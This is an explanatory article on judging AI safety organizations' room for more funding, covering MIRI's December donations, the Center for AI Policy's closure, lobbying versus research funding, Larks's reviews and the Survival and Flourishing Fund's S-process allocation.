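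That donor can't pay for LessWrong alone, either. Lightcone said gifts restricted to the site would not change its decisions unless they exceeded what it already planned to spend there.

Questions about who owns Lighthaven come mostly from weaker sources. According to a June 2026 LessWrong post quoted by CinnasVerses, an anonymous critic, Lightcone owns Lighthaven LLC, which owns the property, and a philanthropist holds an interest-only mortgage on it. CinnasVerses objects that donors are in effect paying the lender, who would keep about $20 million of real estate if Lightcone stopped paying. CinnasVerses had become suspicious because tax filings for 2022 to 2024 listed the venue under another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. That charity used to be Lightcone's parent organization, which may fully explain the listing.

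Lightcone's own accounts support the part of its appeal that matters most to donors. Lightcone reported Lighthaven LLC's finances separately in the appeal and disclosed the $1 million a year in interest. In an ordinary year, the venue's customers cover most of the interest. But the mortgage is interest-only, so the payments never reduce the debt, and donors are keeping the venue open without gradually buying it. If Lightcone closed and sold Lighthaven, the lender would have first claim on the proceeds.

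The former donor reported that friends regretted giving for a different reason, after learning that Lightcone would also rent its venue, Lighthaven, to AI companies. Lighthaven hosted an event at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Lightcone replied that it does not exclude people for disagreeing with it, and that it charges more, potentially a lot more, for events it considers harmful. Donors who object to this would have needed to ask about the rental policy, because it would not appear in a budget.

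### The half-empty thermometer

Many appeals display a running total, and a low one in mid-December looks alarming. MIRI's fundraiser that month shows how misleading this can be.

| When the money came | Direct donations to MIRI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 25 | $514,853 | 29% |
| December 25 to 30 | $705,157 | 39% |
| December 31 | $582,427 | 32% |
| Total | $1,802,437 | 100% |

MIRI received more on the last day of the year than in all the weeks before Christmas. A donor who took December 1 as the start and assumed that gifts would continue at the same daily rate would have forecast about $665,000 by the end of the month, but MIRI received 2.7 times that.

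Even MIRI's count on New Year's Day was too low. In January MIRI put its direct donations at just over $1.6 million, but it later raised the figure to $1.8 million after adding mailed checks, employers' contributions and grants from donor-advised funds (accounts from which people direct gifts to charities).

Many people give late for reasons unrelated to the organization. American donors who want a tax deduction for the year must give by December 31, and some wait until they know their income. MIRI's donors were also trying to secure the full $1.6 million in matching money, so other fundraisers may have a smaller late surge. Still, a donor looking at a December 15 total should compare it with the total on the same date in an earlier year, if the organization will share it.

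MIRI had no recent fundraiser to compare with, but 62% of the money came from 155 returning donors. The other 38% came from 195 new donors, whose gifts would have been much harder to predict.

### Do deadlines make people give?

Fundraisers set deadlines because they expect people to put off giving. Experiments suggest that a deadline can backfire. For *Procrastination and the non-monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion* (2022), Stephen Knowles and colleagues invited people to fill in an online survey in return for a donation to charity. They gave some people a week, some a month and some no deadline. Those with no deadline were the most likely to respond, and those with a month were the least likely. The researchers suggest that a month gave people permission to procrastinate.

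*Now or never!* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2017) tested deadlines on requests for donations and found that people tended to give soon after being asked or not at all. Changing the deadline made little difference.

Neither experiment is much like MIRI's fundraiser, in which about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. Someone deciding on a gift that large may spend weeks on it and consult a tax adviser. But the experiments give reason to doubt that the word "deadline" produces a surge by itself. The MIRI donors who gave on December 31 also had a tax deadline and a matching offer to consider.

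A donor can judge a deadline better by asking what would change the day after it. Lightcone had less than a month of runway in December 2025, so a delay of several weeks could have been serious. AI Safety Camp, which helps people start careers in the field, told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match their gifts until March 31, 2026, up to a remaining $50,000. That deadline was part of the fund's offer, so a donor could check it with the fund. MIRI's own deadline turned out to be flexible, since a donor offered to cover the rest of its fundraising goal in January.

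If a delay would change nothing, a donor can safely wait for better information. The tax deadline does not force a quick choice of charity either, because an American can put money into a donor-advised fund by December 31, take the deduction, and choose the charity in February.

### Marginal Funding Week

During its giving season, the EA Forum runs Marginal Funding Week, when it invites organizations to explain what they would do with extra money. They can write a full post or a short reply in a shared thread, as Ryan Kidd did for MATS in 2025. Their answers address the question GiveWell learned to ask much more closely than a normal appeal does, which tends to focus on past achievements. Readers can also compare many answers in one place and ask questions in public.

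The answers are still advertisements. Only groups that want money have much reason to take part, so a reader won't see the ones that have enough. The Forum has also held a Donation Election the following week, in which users vote on how to divide a pot of money, giving organizations another reason to sound impressive. Nobody checks the replies or requires a group to state its reserves, expected income or what it would do without the donation.

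A reply such as "With $200,000 we would hire two more researchers" leaves open whether the donation would lead to those hires. The group might hire them anyway from its reserves, or it might already have failed to fill the same two jobs. A better reply would give details that a donor could mostly check by the summer, such as "We have nine months of runway and expect $600,000 in renewals. We will hire one researcher whatever happens, and a second only if we raise $200,000 by March, because our preferred candidate has another offer."

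The Forum could make the exercise more reliable by asking each group to begin with its reply from the previous year, how much it then raised, and what it did with the money. Until then, readers can look up last year's reply themselves and ask underneath this year's how much the group raised and what it did with the money.

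## Which parts of GiveWell's method work for research and advocacy groups?

GiveWell developed its method on charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys one product at a known price. AI safety groups have no such product, but much of the method still works for them, though some parts need changes.

| Part of the method | Research groups | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the accounts | Works | Works, but the figures can go out of date within months |
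| Scenario analysis | Works | Works if the scenarios include political events |
| Pipeline of costed projects | Works for staff and computing, not for findings | Works for events and campaigns in the near future |
| Chance of being held back by money | A rough guess, mostly about hiring | A rough guess, mostly about other funders |
| Capacity-relevant funding | Works, but covers most of a small group's budget | The same |
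| Incentive grants | Fail for individual donors | The same |
| Cost-effectiveness bar | Fails as a number, but a donor can grade plans instead | The same |
| Later checks | Work, but results may take years | Work for activities, rarely for influence |

### Accounts, scenarios and project lists

Runway is calculated the same way for a lobbying group as for a mosquito net charity, but old figures can be more misleading for the lobbying group. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws from 2023 to 2025. Its funding fell by more than half in 2025, so its 2024 accounts would have made it look much more financially secure than it was.

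Scenario analysis works for research and advocacy groups with little change. *Support CAIP’s 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, a Manifund appeal from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), describes what the group would do with three sums. With $50,000, it would hold a briefing on Capitol Hill, run a simulated emergency and do some work with Congress. With $250,000, it would do more but still cut several activities. With $400,000, it would carry out the whole plan.

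Most of the project money would pay CAIP's core staff, and CAIP was spending about $133,000 a month. At that rate, $400,000 would cover its entire budget for three months, and $50,000 would cover about 11 days. A donor choosing between project sizes was mostly deciding how long CAIP could stay open, and might not have realized it. GiveWell avoided this problem by asking about total unrestricted funding, and donors to small groups should do the same.

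Lists of projects with their costs are less useful for these groups. A research group can estimate the cost of a new researcher, as Forethought did, but it can't list next year's findings. An advocacy group can plan around the bills Congress has to pass every year. CAIP had submitted 15 proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, but following up on them mostly took existing staff's time, so the list did not amount to a separate funding need.

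GiveWell also estimated the chance that each charity would run short of money. A donor can make the same estimate for a research group by looking at the job offers it plans to make. For a lobbying group, most of the uncertainty is about what a handful of other funders will decide, so a precise percentage would suggest more certainty than the donor has.

GiveWell used the label "capacity-relevant" for the funding that mattered most to a charity's growth. In a group of ten people, nearly every dollar affects growth or survival, so the label doesn't help a donor rank funding gaps. A more helpful question is which hire would let the group use more money next year.

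Incentive grants work for a funder big enough that groups find it worthwhile to apply for its evaluation. A donor with $10,000 doesn't have that influence, but a large AI safety funder could offer similar grants to groups that publish their reserves and past forecasts.

Any donor can follow up on a grant with little effort. Within a year, for example, a donor can find out whether a group hired the people it promised to hire. A group's influence is harder to verify. CAIP reported that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, but said that naming the offices would break Washington's norms.

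### Why research has no cost-effectiveness bar

GiveWell measures very different health programs in multiples of one benchmark. Suppose one AI safety group develops a method for monitoring AI systems and a company adopts it next year, while another group works out a theory that nobody uses for a decade. AI safety has no agreed unit for comparing their work. Counting papers would favor whichever group published more.

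Results can also depend on a few people, and more money can't buy more of their time. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes long explanations of his giving, considered the Center for Human-Compatible AI in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). As far as he knew, its advocacy consisted mainly of the computer scientist Stuart Russell using his standing to argue for regulation. Dickens doubted that Russell was short of money, so he did not think more donations would produce more of this work.

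Waiting for results doesn't solve the problem. MIRI took two decades to conclude that its technical research was going too slowly.

Donors also disagree about how much an extra research project is worth. Dickens built a rough model in which technical research helps only if total spending reaches the amount needed to make advanced AI safe, so an extra dollar matters only if the total ends up very close to that amount. His median guesses were that the problem would cost $100 billion to solve and that people would spend $1 billion on it, but he was so unsure of both figures that they could still turn out to be close.

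With these inputs, policy work did about three times as much good per dollar as technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. If Dickens assumed nearly even odds of solving the problem without government action, research did more good per dollar. He had decided to fund policy before he built the model, and said he would have tried changing the model if its results had not favored policy.

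GiveWell has had to triple an estimate, but Dickens's ratio can change more than 300-fold without any new facts about a particular group. A numerical bar would therefore mostly reflect the donor's general views about AI.

### Advocacy depends on events and opponents

CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought Congress would probably act on AI only after a mass movement or a disaster forced it to. CAIP therefore wanted to write a bill and build relationships before a crisis. He believed advocates had missed such a chance in spring 2023 because they had no concrete policy to offer when Congress was alarmed about AI.

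If he was right, the value of a year's funding depends heavily on events that a group can't predict when it sets its budget. A lobbying group can still describe what it would do if Congress did nothing, if a bill came close to a vote, or if an AI system caused a disaster. The donor has to judge how likely each is.

Lobbyists need months or years to build relationships, so a group that hires one a week before a vote will get little for its money. In election campaigns, US law caps what one person can give directly to a congressional candidate at $7,000 for the primary and general election combined, so a campaign may badly need more donors and still be unable to accept more from those who have reached the cap.

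Opponents can also respond to advocacy with more lobbying of their own. If the next $1 million for safety groups leads a company to spend $5 million more, it may achieve less than the last $1 million did. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 after heavy industry lobbying. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.95 million lobbying the federal government, seven times what it had spent the year before, and Congress dropped a chip export measure that Nvidia opposed. The lobbying may not have caused either result.

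Advocates may compete for attention as well. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer might have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A new group could take up time that another group would have used better. A former CAIP employee replied that good advocacy increases interest, and pointed out that Representative Bill Foster attended other AI safety events after visiting CAIP's demonstrations, though he may already have been interested.

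Advocacy can also do harm, for example by tying AI safety to one political party or helping to pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. Additional funding for an advocacy group can therefore do more harm than good, which is a worse outcome for a donor than wasted money.

### How Animal Charity Evaluators grades plans

Animal Charity Evaluators has faced many of the same problems, because some of the groups it reviews campaign for changes in law and company policy. It says many such programs don't suit cost-effectiveness analysis. The method it used in 2025, described in its *Evaluation Criteria*, relies on judging a charity's plans one at a time.

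It asks for several years of financial and staffing records, and for the charity's plans if its revenue rises, falls or stays about the same over the next two years. It then grades each growth plan on a seven-step scale from very low to very high effectiveness. The grade depends on the evidence for the program, the political setting, and whether success requires a difficult hire. Plans that might backfire go at the bottom of the scale.

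A charity's room for more funding is the total cost of its plans graded "moderate/high" or better. Its funding capacity, the total it could use well in a year, is that amount plus its current revenue. Here is an invented charity with revenue of $1.8 million.

| Plan | Grade | Cost | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand a successful campaign | High | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Start a well-reasoned program with little evidence behind it | Moderate/high | $200,000 | $200,000 |
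| Enter a country where the government may block the work | Moderate | $300,000 | $0 |
| Add six months of reserves | Not graded | $900,000 | Noted separately |

The charity has $600,000 of room for more funding and a capacity of $2.4 million. Animal Charity Evaluators leaves reserves out of this calculation because they are a one-time cost. It still considers them a good use of money, and suggests that charities with no reserves target hold at least a year's spending. It also checks that a charity could use the extra money a recommendation is likely to bring, which it assumes is at least $200,000 a year.

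An AI safety donor could copy most of Animal Charity Evaluators' method. Grades don't require a common unit, and they show other people which plans the evaluator doubts. They still depend on judgment, and the cutoff is abrupt. Animal Charity Evaluators counts the full cost of a "moderate/high" plan toward room for more funding, even though it might not fully fund the plan itself, but counts none of the cost of a plan one grade lower.

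The larger problem is that the sum starts from current revenue. If the invented charity lost a donor who gave $700,000 a year, it would need that much to keep its existing programs going, and the $600,000 would include none of it. Animal Charity Evaluators acknowledges that losing a major funder would make its estimate too low, and it checks in with its recommended charities twice a year. Its *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) reports that it paid out $1,897,538 in February and describes how charities used the $821,224 paid out the previous August. For an AI safety group, a forecast of next year's revenue would be a better starting point than current revenue.

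### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers and had ten staff by January 2025. It wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a new government office block unsafe ones.

In 2024 CAIP was short of staff but not of money. Green-Lowe said that several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Recruiting a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money to pay that person for a year took about one hour. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and six other funders turned CAIP down. That May, Green-Lowe appealed to the public and warned that CAIP would have to close within 30 days.

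| CAIP in May 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Minimum budget for the existing team | $1.6 million a year |
| Cash | About $150,000 |
| Income over the previous 12 months | $545,000 |
| Cost of operating from June to December | About $930,000 |

The income figure comes from the Center for AI Policy's appeal on Manifund, which also gives a slightly higher annual budget of $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $288,000, more than half of the income, and one private donor gave $250,000.

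CAIP's cash would run out at the end of May. It had five possible sources of money, but one would not announce its grants until June and another would probably not pay until September or October. A donor who subtracted all expected grants from the year's budget would have missed the danger, because some of the money would have arrived after the staff had gone.

Green-Lowe argued that CAIP could not shrink. It had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed policy, media and organizing staff behind them. When CAIP lacked some of these roles, congressional offices asked awkward questions about whom it represented. But CAIP had averaged only about six full-time staff over its life, so a team of six could probably have achieved something worthwhile.

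Small donors had a coordination problem. The $10,000 that Dickens decided to give covered about two days of CAIP's expenses. Another reader was unwilling to give alone but would have joined a pact that released the money only if CAIP raised enough to survive. Manifund offered something similar, since CAIP would receive nothing if pledges fell short of $50,000, but CAIP could have reached that minimum and still closed 11 days later. Green-Lowe offered to organize a campaign with a higher minimum if enough people wanted one.

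CAIP closed after two years for lack of funding. Kraus announced the closure in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, and said new donations might still revive the organization, but they did not.

### What CAIP's closure proves

CAIP needed the money. Unlike Lightcone, it failed to raise enough and closed. No other funder covered the shortfall, and a gift of around $900,000 in May would probably have kept it open for the rest of the year.

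It is much less clear whether that would have been a good use of $900,000. CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or about 50 a quarter, one for every ten members of Congress. It helped edit three bills, none of which passed. It also wrote detailed model legislation, which could have been valuable after a crisis. The former employee still thought the work was worthwhile, but said CAIP's staff didn't really know how much impact it had.

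The closure doesn't show that CAIP's work was bad, either. Green-Lowe said the funders who refused gave no specific criticisms. Some preferred other projects, some doubted that politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP was a poor use of money. After talking to people who knew the funders' thinking, the former employee gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked a clear direction, and two founding members had left early. Nobody the employee spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

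Neel Nanda warned donors about adverse selection, meaning that a group every large funder has rejected is more likely than average to have a hidden problem. Funders often know things the public doesn't and have reasons to keep criticism private. If CAIP's only problem had been that politics was awkward for large funders, he would have expected them to recommend it to donors with fewer constraints.

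The head of a small group that Dickens reviewed also addressed this in a comment on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, writing that the group had received only a preliminary grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that this should lower readers' opinion of its work but raise their estimate of what another donation would add. Suppose a donor values a group's work at 10 points and thinks there is a 50% chance that its survival depends on new donors, so funding it is worth 5 points. After several other funders refuse, the donor lowers the value to 6 but raises the chance to 90%, so funding it is now worth 5.4. The two effects nearly cancel, so the donor needs to know why the funders refused.

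CAIP also warned that no other organization would take over its work. That was at least partly wrong, because ControlAI, which also lobbies about the risk of extinction, expanded from Britain to the United States in 2025. But the former employee knew of no group still developing comparably ambitious legislation.

### Are lobbying groups shorter of money than research groups?

In 2026 a writer on the EA Forum urged donors to stop funding AI safety research and give to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups instead. According to the writer, several research and training charities had received tens of millions of dollars the year before, while the biggest 501(c)(4) safety group had spent only $310,000 on lobbying. The charities' figures are for money received and the lobbying figure is for money spent on one activity, so the gap between them doesn't measure the difference in funding.

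| Organization | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Nearly $40 million | Coefficient Giving's support in 2025 |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | One Coefficient Giving grant |
| BlueDot | $25.6 million | Coefficient Giving's general support in 2025 |
| Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) | $20 million | One donation from Anthropic |
| CAIP, a 501(c)(4) | $1.6 million | Minimum annual budget in 2025 |
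| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) | $0.3 million | Lobbying spending in 2025 |

A grant may cover several years and all of an organization's work, while reported lobbying spending covers one year and leaves out much of the cost of influencing policy. Compared with the $310,000, CAIP's budget was five times as large even as the group was running out of money, and Anthropic's donation to Public First Action was about 65 times as large.

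The former CAIP employee offers a better comparison, estimating that about 2.5% of AI safety money, or roughly $20 million of $800 million a year, goes to direct advocacy. The plausible range is 1% to 15%, and Anthropic's donation alone would double the estimate. Even at 15%, research and other work would get most of the money. One reason for advocacy's small share is that many foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching programs can't or won't give to groups with 501(c)(4) status.

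The writer also compared safety groups with 11 large technology companies, which spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. But those companies also lobby on taxes and competition law, and being outspent does not prove that a group has room for more funding, which depends on what it would do with the next donation.

The evidence is mixed on whether these groups need more money. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, wrote in reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025) that the AI Policy Network had money for most of 2026, though he still thought it worth funding. A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin supported the Future of Life Institute's lobbying arm, and a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) could not tell what another donation there would achieve. ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in 2026. Other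 groups were looking for money.

Hiring may also limit how much funding groups can use. Most AI safety advocates have at least ten years of experience, and younger people have few ways to start. But a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience complained of seeing only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of searching. If that is common, more money could let some groups hire more people.

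American donors also have to consider tax. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) can't deduct the first 0.5% of income, which is $25,000. The other $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax:

cost of the gift = $1,000,000 − (0.35 × $975,000) = $658,750

For the same personal cost, this donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group, since that gift isn't deductible. The group would need to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to make the two gifts equally valuable. A smaller donor whose giving all falls below the 0.5% floor gets no federal deduction either way, so the lobbying group would only need to do the same amount of good per dollar.

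Dickens agreed that advocacy was short of money but thought tax category was the wrong way to divide the groups. He said that PauseAI US, which organizes protests, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, both needed money even though they are 501(c)(3) groups. He was not convinced that legal obstacles explained much of the shortage, because most large funders avoid this kind of advocacy in either tax category. The 2026 writer accepted that the split between research and advocacy mattered more than tax category, but still thought the funding gap was widest for 501(c)(4) groups.

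Stein-Perlman suggested looking beyond both categories, to politicians and political action committees. He thought some donations to them would do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He didn't publish a calculation, but offered to explain privately to people considering giving $20,000 or more. His estimate may not hold after the November 2026 midterm elections.

### Michael Dickens's reviews

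Dickens's reviews show what one donor can do without an evaluator's access. For the 2024 review, he listed every AI policy group he could find and spent an hour or two on each, stopping as soon as he found a reason not to donate. He avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded because he distrusted its judgment on AI policy, and said the groups' room for more funding was not a factor.

Room for more funding did affect his other decisions. He was impressed by the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk but passed over the group, partly because it had already received $9 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He liked the AI Policy Institute's opinion polls but expected each additional poll to add much less. CAIP made his shortlist, partly because it was well short of its $1.6 million budget for 2025, but he gave mainly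 to PauseAI US.

He also gave $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests messages about AI risk on the public, because he expected it to run many tests for little money. In his 2025 review he decided against giving more, partly because he was unsure how well message testing could scale. He didn't need a cost-effectiveness bar to make this judgment about diminishing returns.

PauseAI US was again his favorite tax-deductible group in 2025. Its appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, gave a 2025 budget of $440,000 and set a goal of $1 million for 2026, to extend its runway and hire beyond its staff of three. At the 2025 rate of spending, $1 million would last 27 months. The appeal did not split the goal between runway and new staff, so a donor who wanted to fund growth would have had to ask how much would go to hiring.

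Dickens started looking seriously at lobbying groups in late September 2025, and a month later he still had too many unanswered questions to choose one. ControlAI was his tentative favorite, largely because it wrote openly about what it did. Choosing this way favors groups that publish a lot, and Dickens had pointed out the year before that writing for donors takes time away from a group's work.

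## How have donors and evaluators compared AI safety organizations' need for money?

Michael Dickens reviewed groups mainly to decide where to send his own donation. Others have tried to compare most of the field. From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous EA Forum writer Larks compared each group's research with its budget, and its savings with its plans. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of evaluators to draw a curve for each applicant showing how valuable each additional dollar would be, then uses software to divide the money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has sat on that panel four times, publishes lists of groups labeled by how much money each one needs.

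### Larks's annual reviews

Larks read the papers each group had published over the past year and weighed them against its budget. He then estimated how urgently it needed money. His formula in 2018 was a version of runway:

years of reserves = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed)

Suppose a group has $1 million in cash, a $2 million budget, and a promise of $1 million from a regular funder. Its cash covers six months of spending, but Larks's formula gives a full year because it subtracts the promised $1 million from the budget. Some groups sent Larks more elaborate calculations, but he preferred one he could apply to all of them, and he called the results only suggestive. If the same grant is counted as cash and also subtracted from the budget, the formula makes a group look richer than it is.

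Larks thought a year of reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more, so he discounted appeals from charities that wanted larger reserves. He also worried that a group with large reserves could ignore its donors. He reasoned that if cautious charities cut their spending to make their money last, donors would decide they needed even less. The most cautious would eventually shrink to nothing, and the money would go to groups that turned it into research sooner. But spending so promptly is risky, as it was for the Center for AI Policy, which had about a month of cash when it made its last appeal.

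The later history of three groups gives a rough check on his figures.

| Group | What Larks reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | About 1.5 years of reserves and a 2019 budget of $4.8 million | It received $4.5 million in contributions in 2019 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 2021 | $3.5 million in cash, or two to three years of runway, and no active fundraising | The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for it in 2025 |
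| Future of Humanity Institute, 2021 | No figures, because Oxford University had banned it from fundraising | It closed in April 2024 |

MIRI's ratio correctly suggested that it did not urgently need money, since the next year's gifts covered nearly its whole budget. Larks had heard that the Future of Humanity Institute had enough money to last until fundraising resumed, but the institute depended on Oxford and closed because the university later declined to renew its staff's contracts. No ratio could have revealed that problem. GovAI had been part of the institute until 2021 and left partly to gain more independence from Oxford.

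Comparing an organization's papers with its budget measured its average results, so it could not show what another donation would achieve. It also favored groups that published a lot. Larks focused on papers partly because they were easier to measure than outreach, and in 2018 he thought campaigning among the general public probably did more harm than good. A group like PauseAI US would have scored badly no matter how much it needed money.

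In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private and published almost nothing, so Larks had little output to weigh against MIRI's budget of several million dollars. He did not want to push researchers into publishing dangerous ideas to win donations, but he also did not want donors to fund anyone who claimed to have important secrets. He considered having large donors read the private work and vouch for it, but he knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

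Larks stopped after six years. The reviews took a great deal of time, and he had accumulated conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose. In the last review he told readers to assume he might have a conflict with any group in it. He also thought small donors had little left to gain from his work, because they faced three choices:

- They could give to a large group that the big funders supported, in which case their gift would mostly replace a big funder's money.
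- They could give to a large group that the big funders had rejected, and would quite likely be making a mistake.
- They could give to a small group the big funders had never heard of, which Larks probably couldn't help them find.

This argument depended on the big funders continuing to give. One of the two he named was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to AI safety. It went bankrupt in November 2022, and its grantees had to look for other funding. A funder may also turn down a group for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Open Philanthropy, for example, endorsed Forethought but couldn't fund it. A commenter suggested that the reviews might still be worth writing if the big funders read them and changed their minds.

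### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its S-process (short for "simulation process") replaces the single funding gap with a curve of marginal value, the slope of the returns function. A round goes roughly like this:

1. Groups apply. Nearly all of those the panel considers have first won a "speculation grant," an advance from someone the fund trusts.
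2. Each evaluator gives each applicant a curve. In the 2021 version, the evaluator chose the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worthless, and how the line between them bent.
3. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue, and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, according to how much he values each one's judgment.
5. The software gives $1,000 to the evaluator with the highest marginal value to Tallinn, and passes it to the applicant that this evaluator values most at that point. It then moves down both curves and repeats until the money runs out.
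6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose there is one evaluator and two applicants, A and B. The value of an additional dollar to A starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $1 million. For B, it starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $3 million. If A has received $*a* million and B has received $*b* million, the next dollar is worth 10 − 10*a* at A and 6 − 2*b* at B.

The first $400,000 all goes to A, whose value falls from 10 to 6. After that the software keeps the two values equal. With $1 million to give, *b* is 1 − *a*:

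10 − 10*a* = 6 − 2(1 − *a*), so *a* = 0.5

| Money to give | A receives | B receives | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0 | 6 |
| $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 5 |
| $2 million | $0.67 million | $1.33 million | 3.3 |
| $4 million | $1 million | $3 million | 0 |

A donor can't work out these answers from the groups' funding gaps, which are $1 million for A and $3 million for B. By the evaluator's numbers, a donor with $1 million who filled the better group's gap first would give it all to A and do 23% less good than with the even split. Dividing the money in proportion to the gaps would give A $250,000 and B $750,000, and would do 6% less good than the even split.

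The curves also give applicants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A persuades the evaluator that it could use $2 million instead of $1 million, while the value of its first dollar stays at 10. A's share of a $2 million budget then rises from $0.67 million to $1.14 million, which is $140,000 more than it can use. An applicant can therefore gain from a plausible story about how it would spend a very large sum, even if it never expects to receive that much.

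The three settings also could only produce a falling curve, in which the first dollar is the most valuable. Such a curve can't represent an experiment that is worthless without $200,000 for two engineers, so the software might allocate only $90,000. To prevent this, an evaluator can enter high values all the way to $200,000 or raise the problem with Tallinn before the amounts become final. Groups close to shutting down have the same problem, since half of what they need to survive may only delay closure by a few months.

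### One enthusiast or broad support

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that two organizations can reach a large total in very different ways. The 2025 round had a main panel of six evaluators and two panels of three, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom. The evaluators don't vote, and an applicant can get a lot of money because one of them rates it very highly. To balance this, the fund added a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves.

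| Source of the recommendation | MIRI | FAR AI, a research nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel | $46,000 | $63,000 |
| Freedom panel | $1,561,000 | $10,000 |
| Fairness panel | $0 | $170,000 |
| Average of all evaluators | $0 | $676,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $919,000 |

Three people on the freedom panel account for 97% of MIRI's total. FAR AI got nearly three-quarters of its money from the average, which suggests that many evaluators thought fairly well of it but few made it a favorite. MIRI's result should encourage donors who share the freedom panel's outlook, but other donors should give it much less weight than the total suggests.

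The main panel also had a conflict of interest, since two of its six members were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president. In the 2021 round, evaluators could answer questions about a group they had ties to but couldn't recommend money for it. If the same rule applied in 2025, Bourgon and Soares couldn't support MIRI, which may partly explain the panel's low figure for it. People who know AI safety groups well often work for one, so a panel without conflicts would probably know less.

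### The lists of next-best grants

The fund's rounds tend to exceed their first estimates. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, none of its rounds from 2019 to 2024 came in below the announced range. For the 2024 round, that range was $5 million to $15 million. The evaluators recommended $19.0 million, and the total came to $19.9 million including advances that exceeded the final recommendations (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

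After its 2024 grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reran its allocation software with a larger hypothetical budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows other donors which groups would have received the next $5 million or $10 million. It leaves out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the group's request.

This estimate is of where more money would do the most good after the fund has paid its grants, so a donor could use it almost directly. The next year's recommendations show how long such an estimate stays useful.

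| Group | Recommended in 2024 | Share of the next $10 million | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $640,000 | $289,000 |
| MATS | $639,000 | $440,000 | $289,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $410,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | $90,000 | Closed |
| METR | $204,000 | $120,000 | $548,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | Not listed | $1,607,000 |

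The Center for AI Safety had the largest share of the hypothetical $10 million, but a year later its recommendation had fallen to a quarter of its previous size, while MIRI's had grown thirtyfold. Some of these changes make sense, since MATS had large new support from Coefficient Giving and MIRI had gone from full reserves to preparing a fundraiser. But none of the publicly named main-panel evaluators served in both years. The fund publishes the amounts without the curves or reasons behind them, so outsiders can't tell how much of a change comes from a group's needs and how much from the new evaluators' tastes.

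The Center for AI Policy would have received none of the next $5 million and $90,000 of the next $10 million, enough for about three weeks at its 2025 rate of spending. This was useful to anyone considering a rescue in early 2025, because it suggested that a panel that had just recommended $288,000 for it saw much better uses for additional money.

The 2025 round allotted $34.3 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $29 million of it went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which a group could collect only if other donors gave too. Matching pledges made up most of the amount recommended for MIRI and $696,000 of the $756,000 for GovAI. A donor forecasting a group's income shouldn't count an unclaimed pledge in full. Donors who were going to give anyway can do more good by giving to a group with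 an unclaimed pledge, if the pledge would otherwise go unclaimed.

The fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), this time for the next $5 million and $15 million. METR's share was $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the following $10 million, while the shares for SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, were $780,000 and $170,000. A donor with $50,000 would therefore use the list differently from one with $10 million. The smaller donor would look at the $5 million column, which shows the most urgent uses. Part of the difference between the two sets of shares may come from the method, because the fund used a simpler rule to divide the later $10 million among evaluators.

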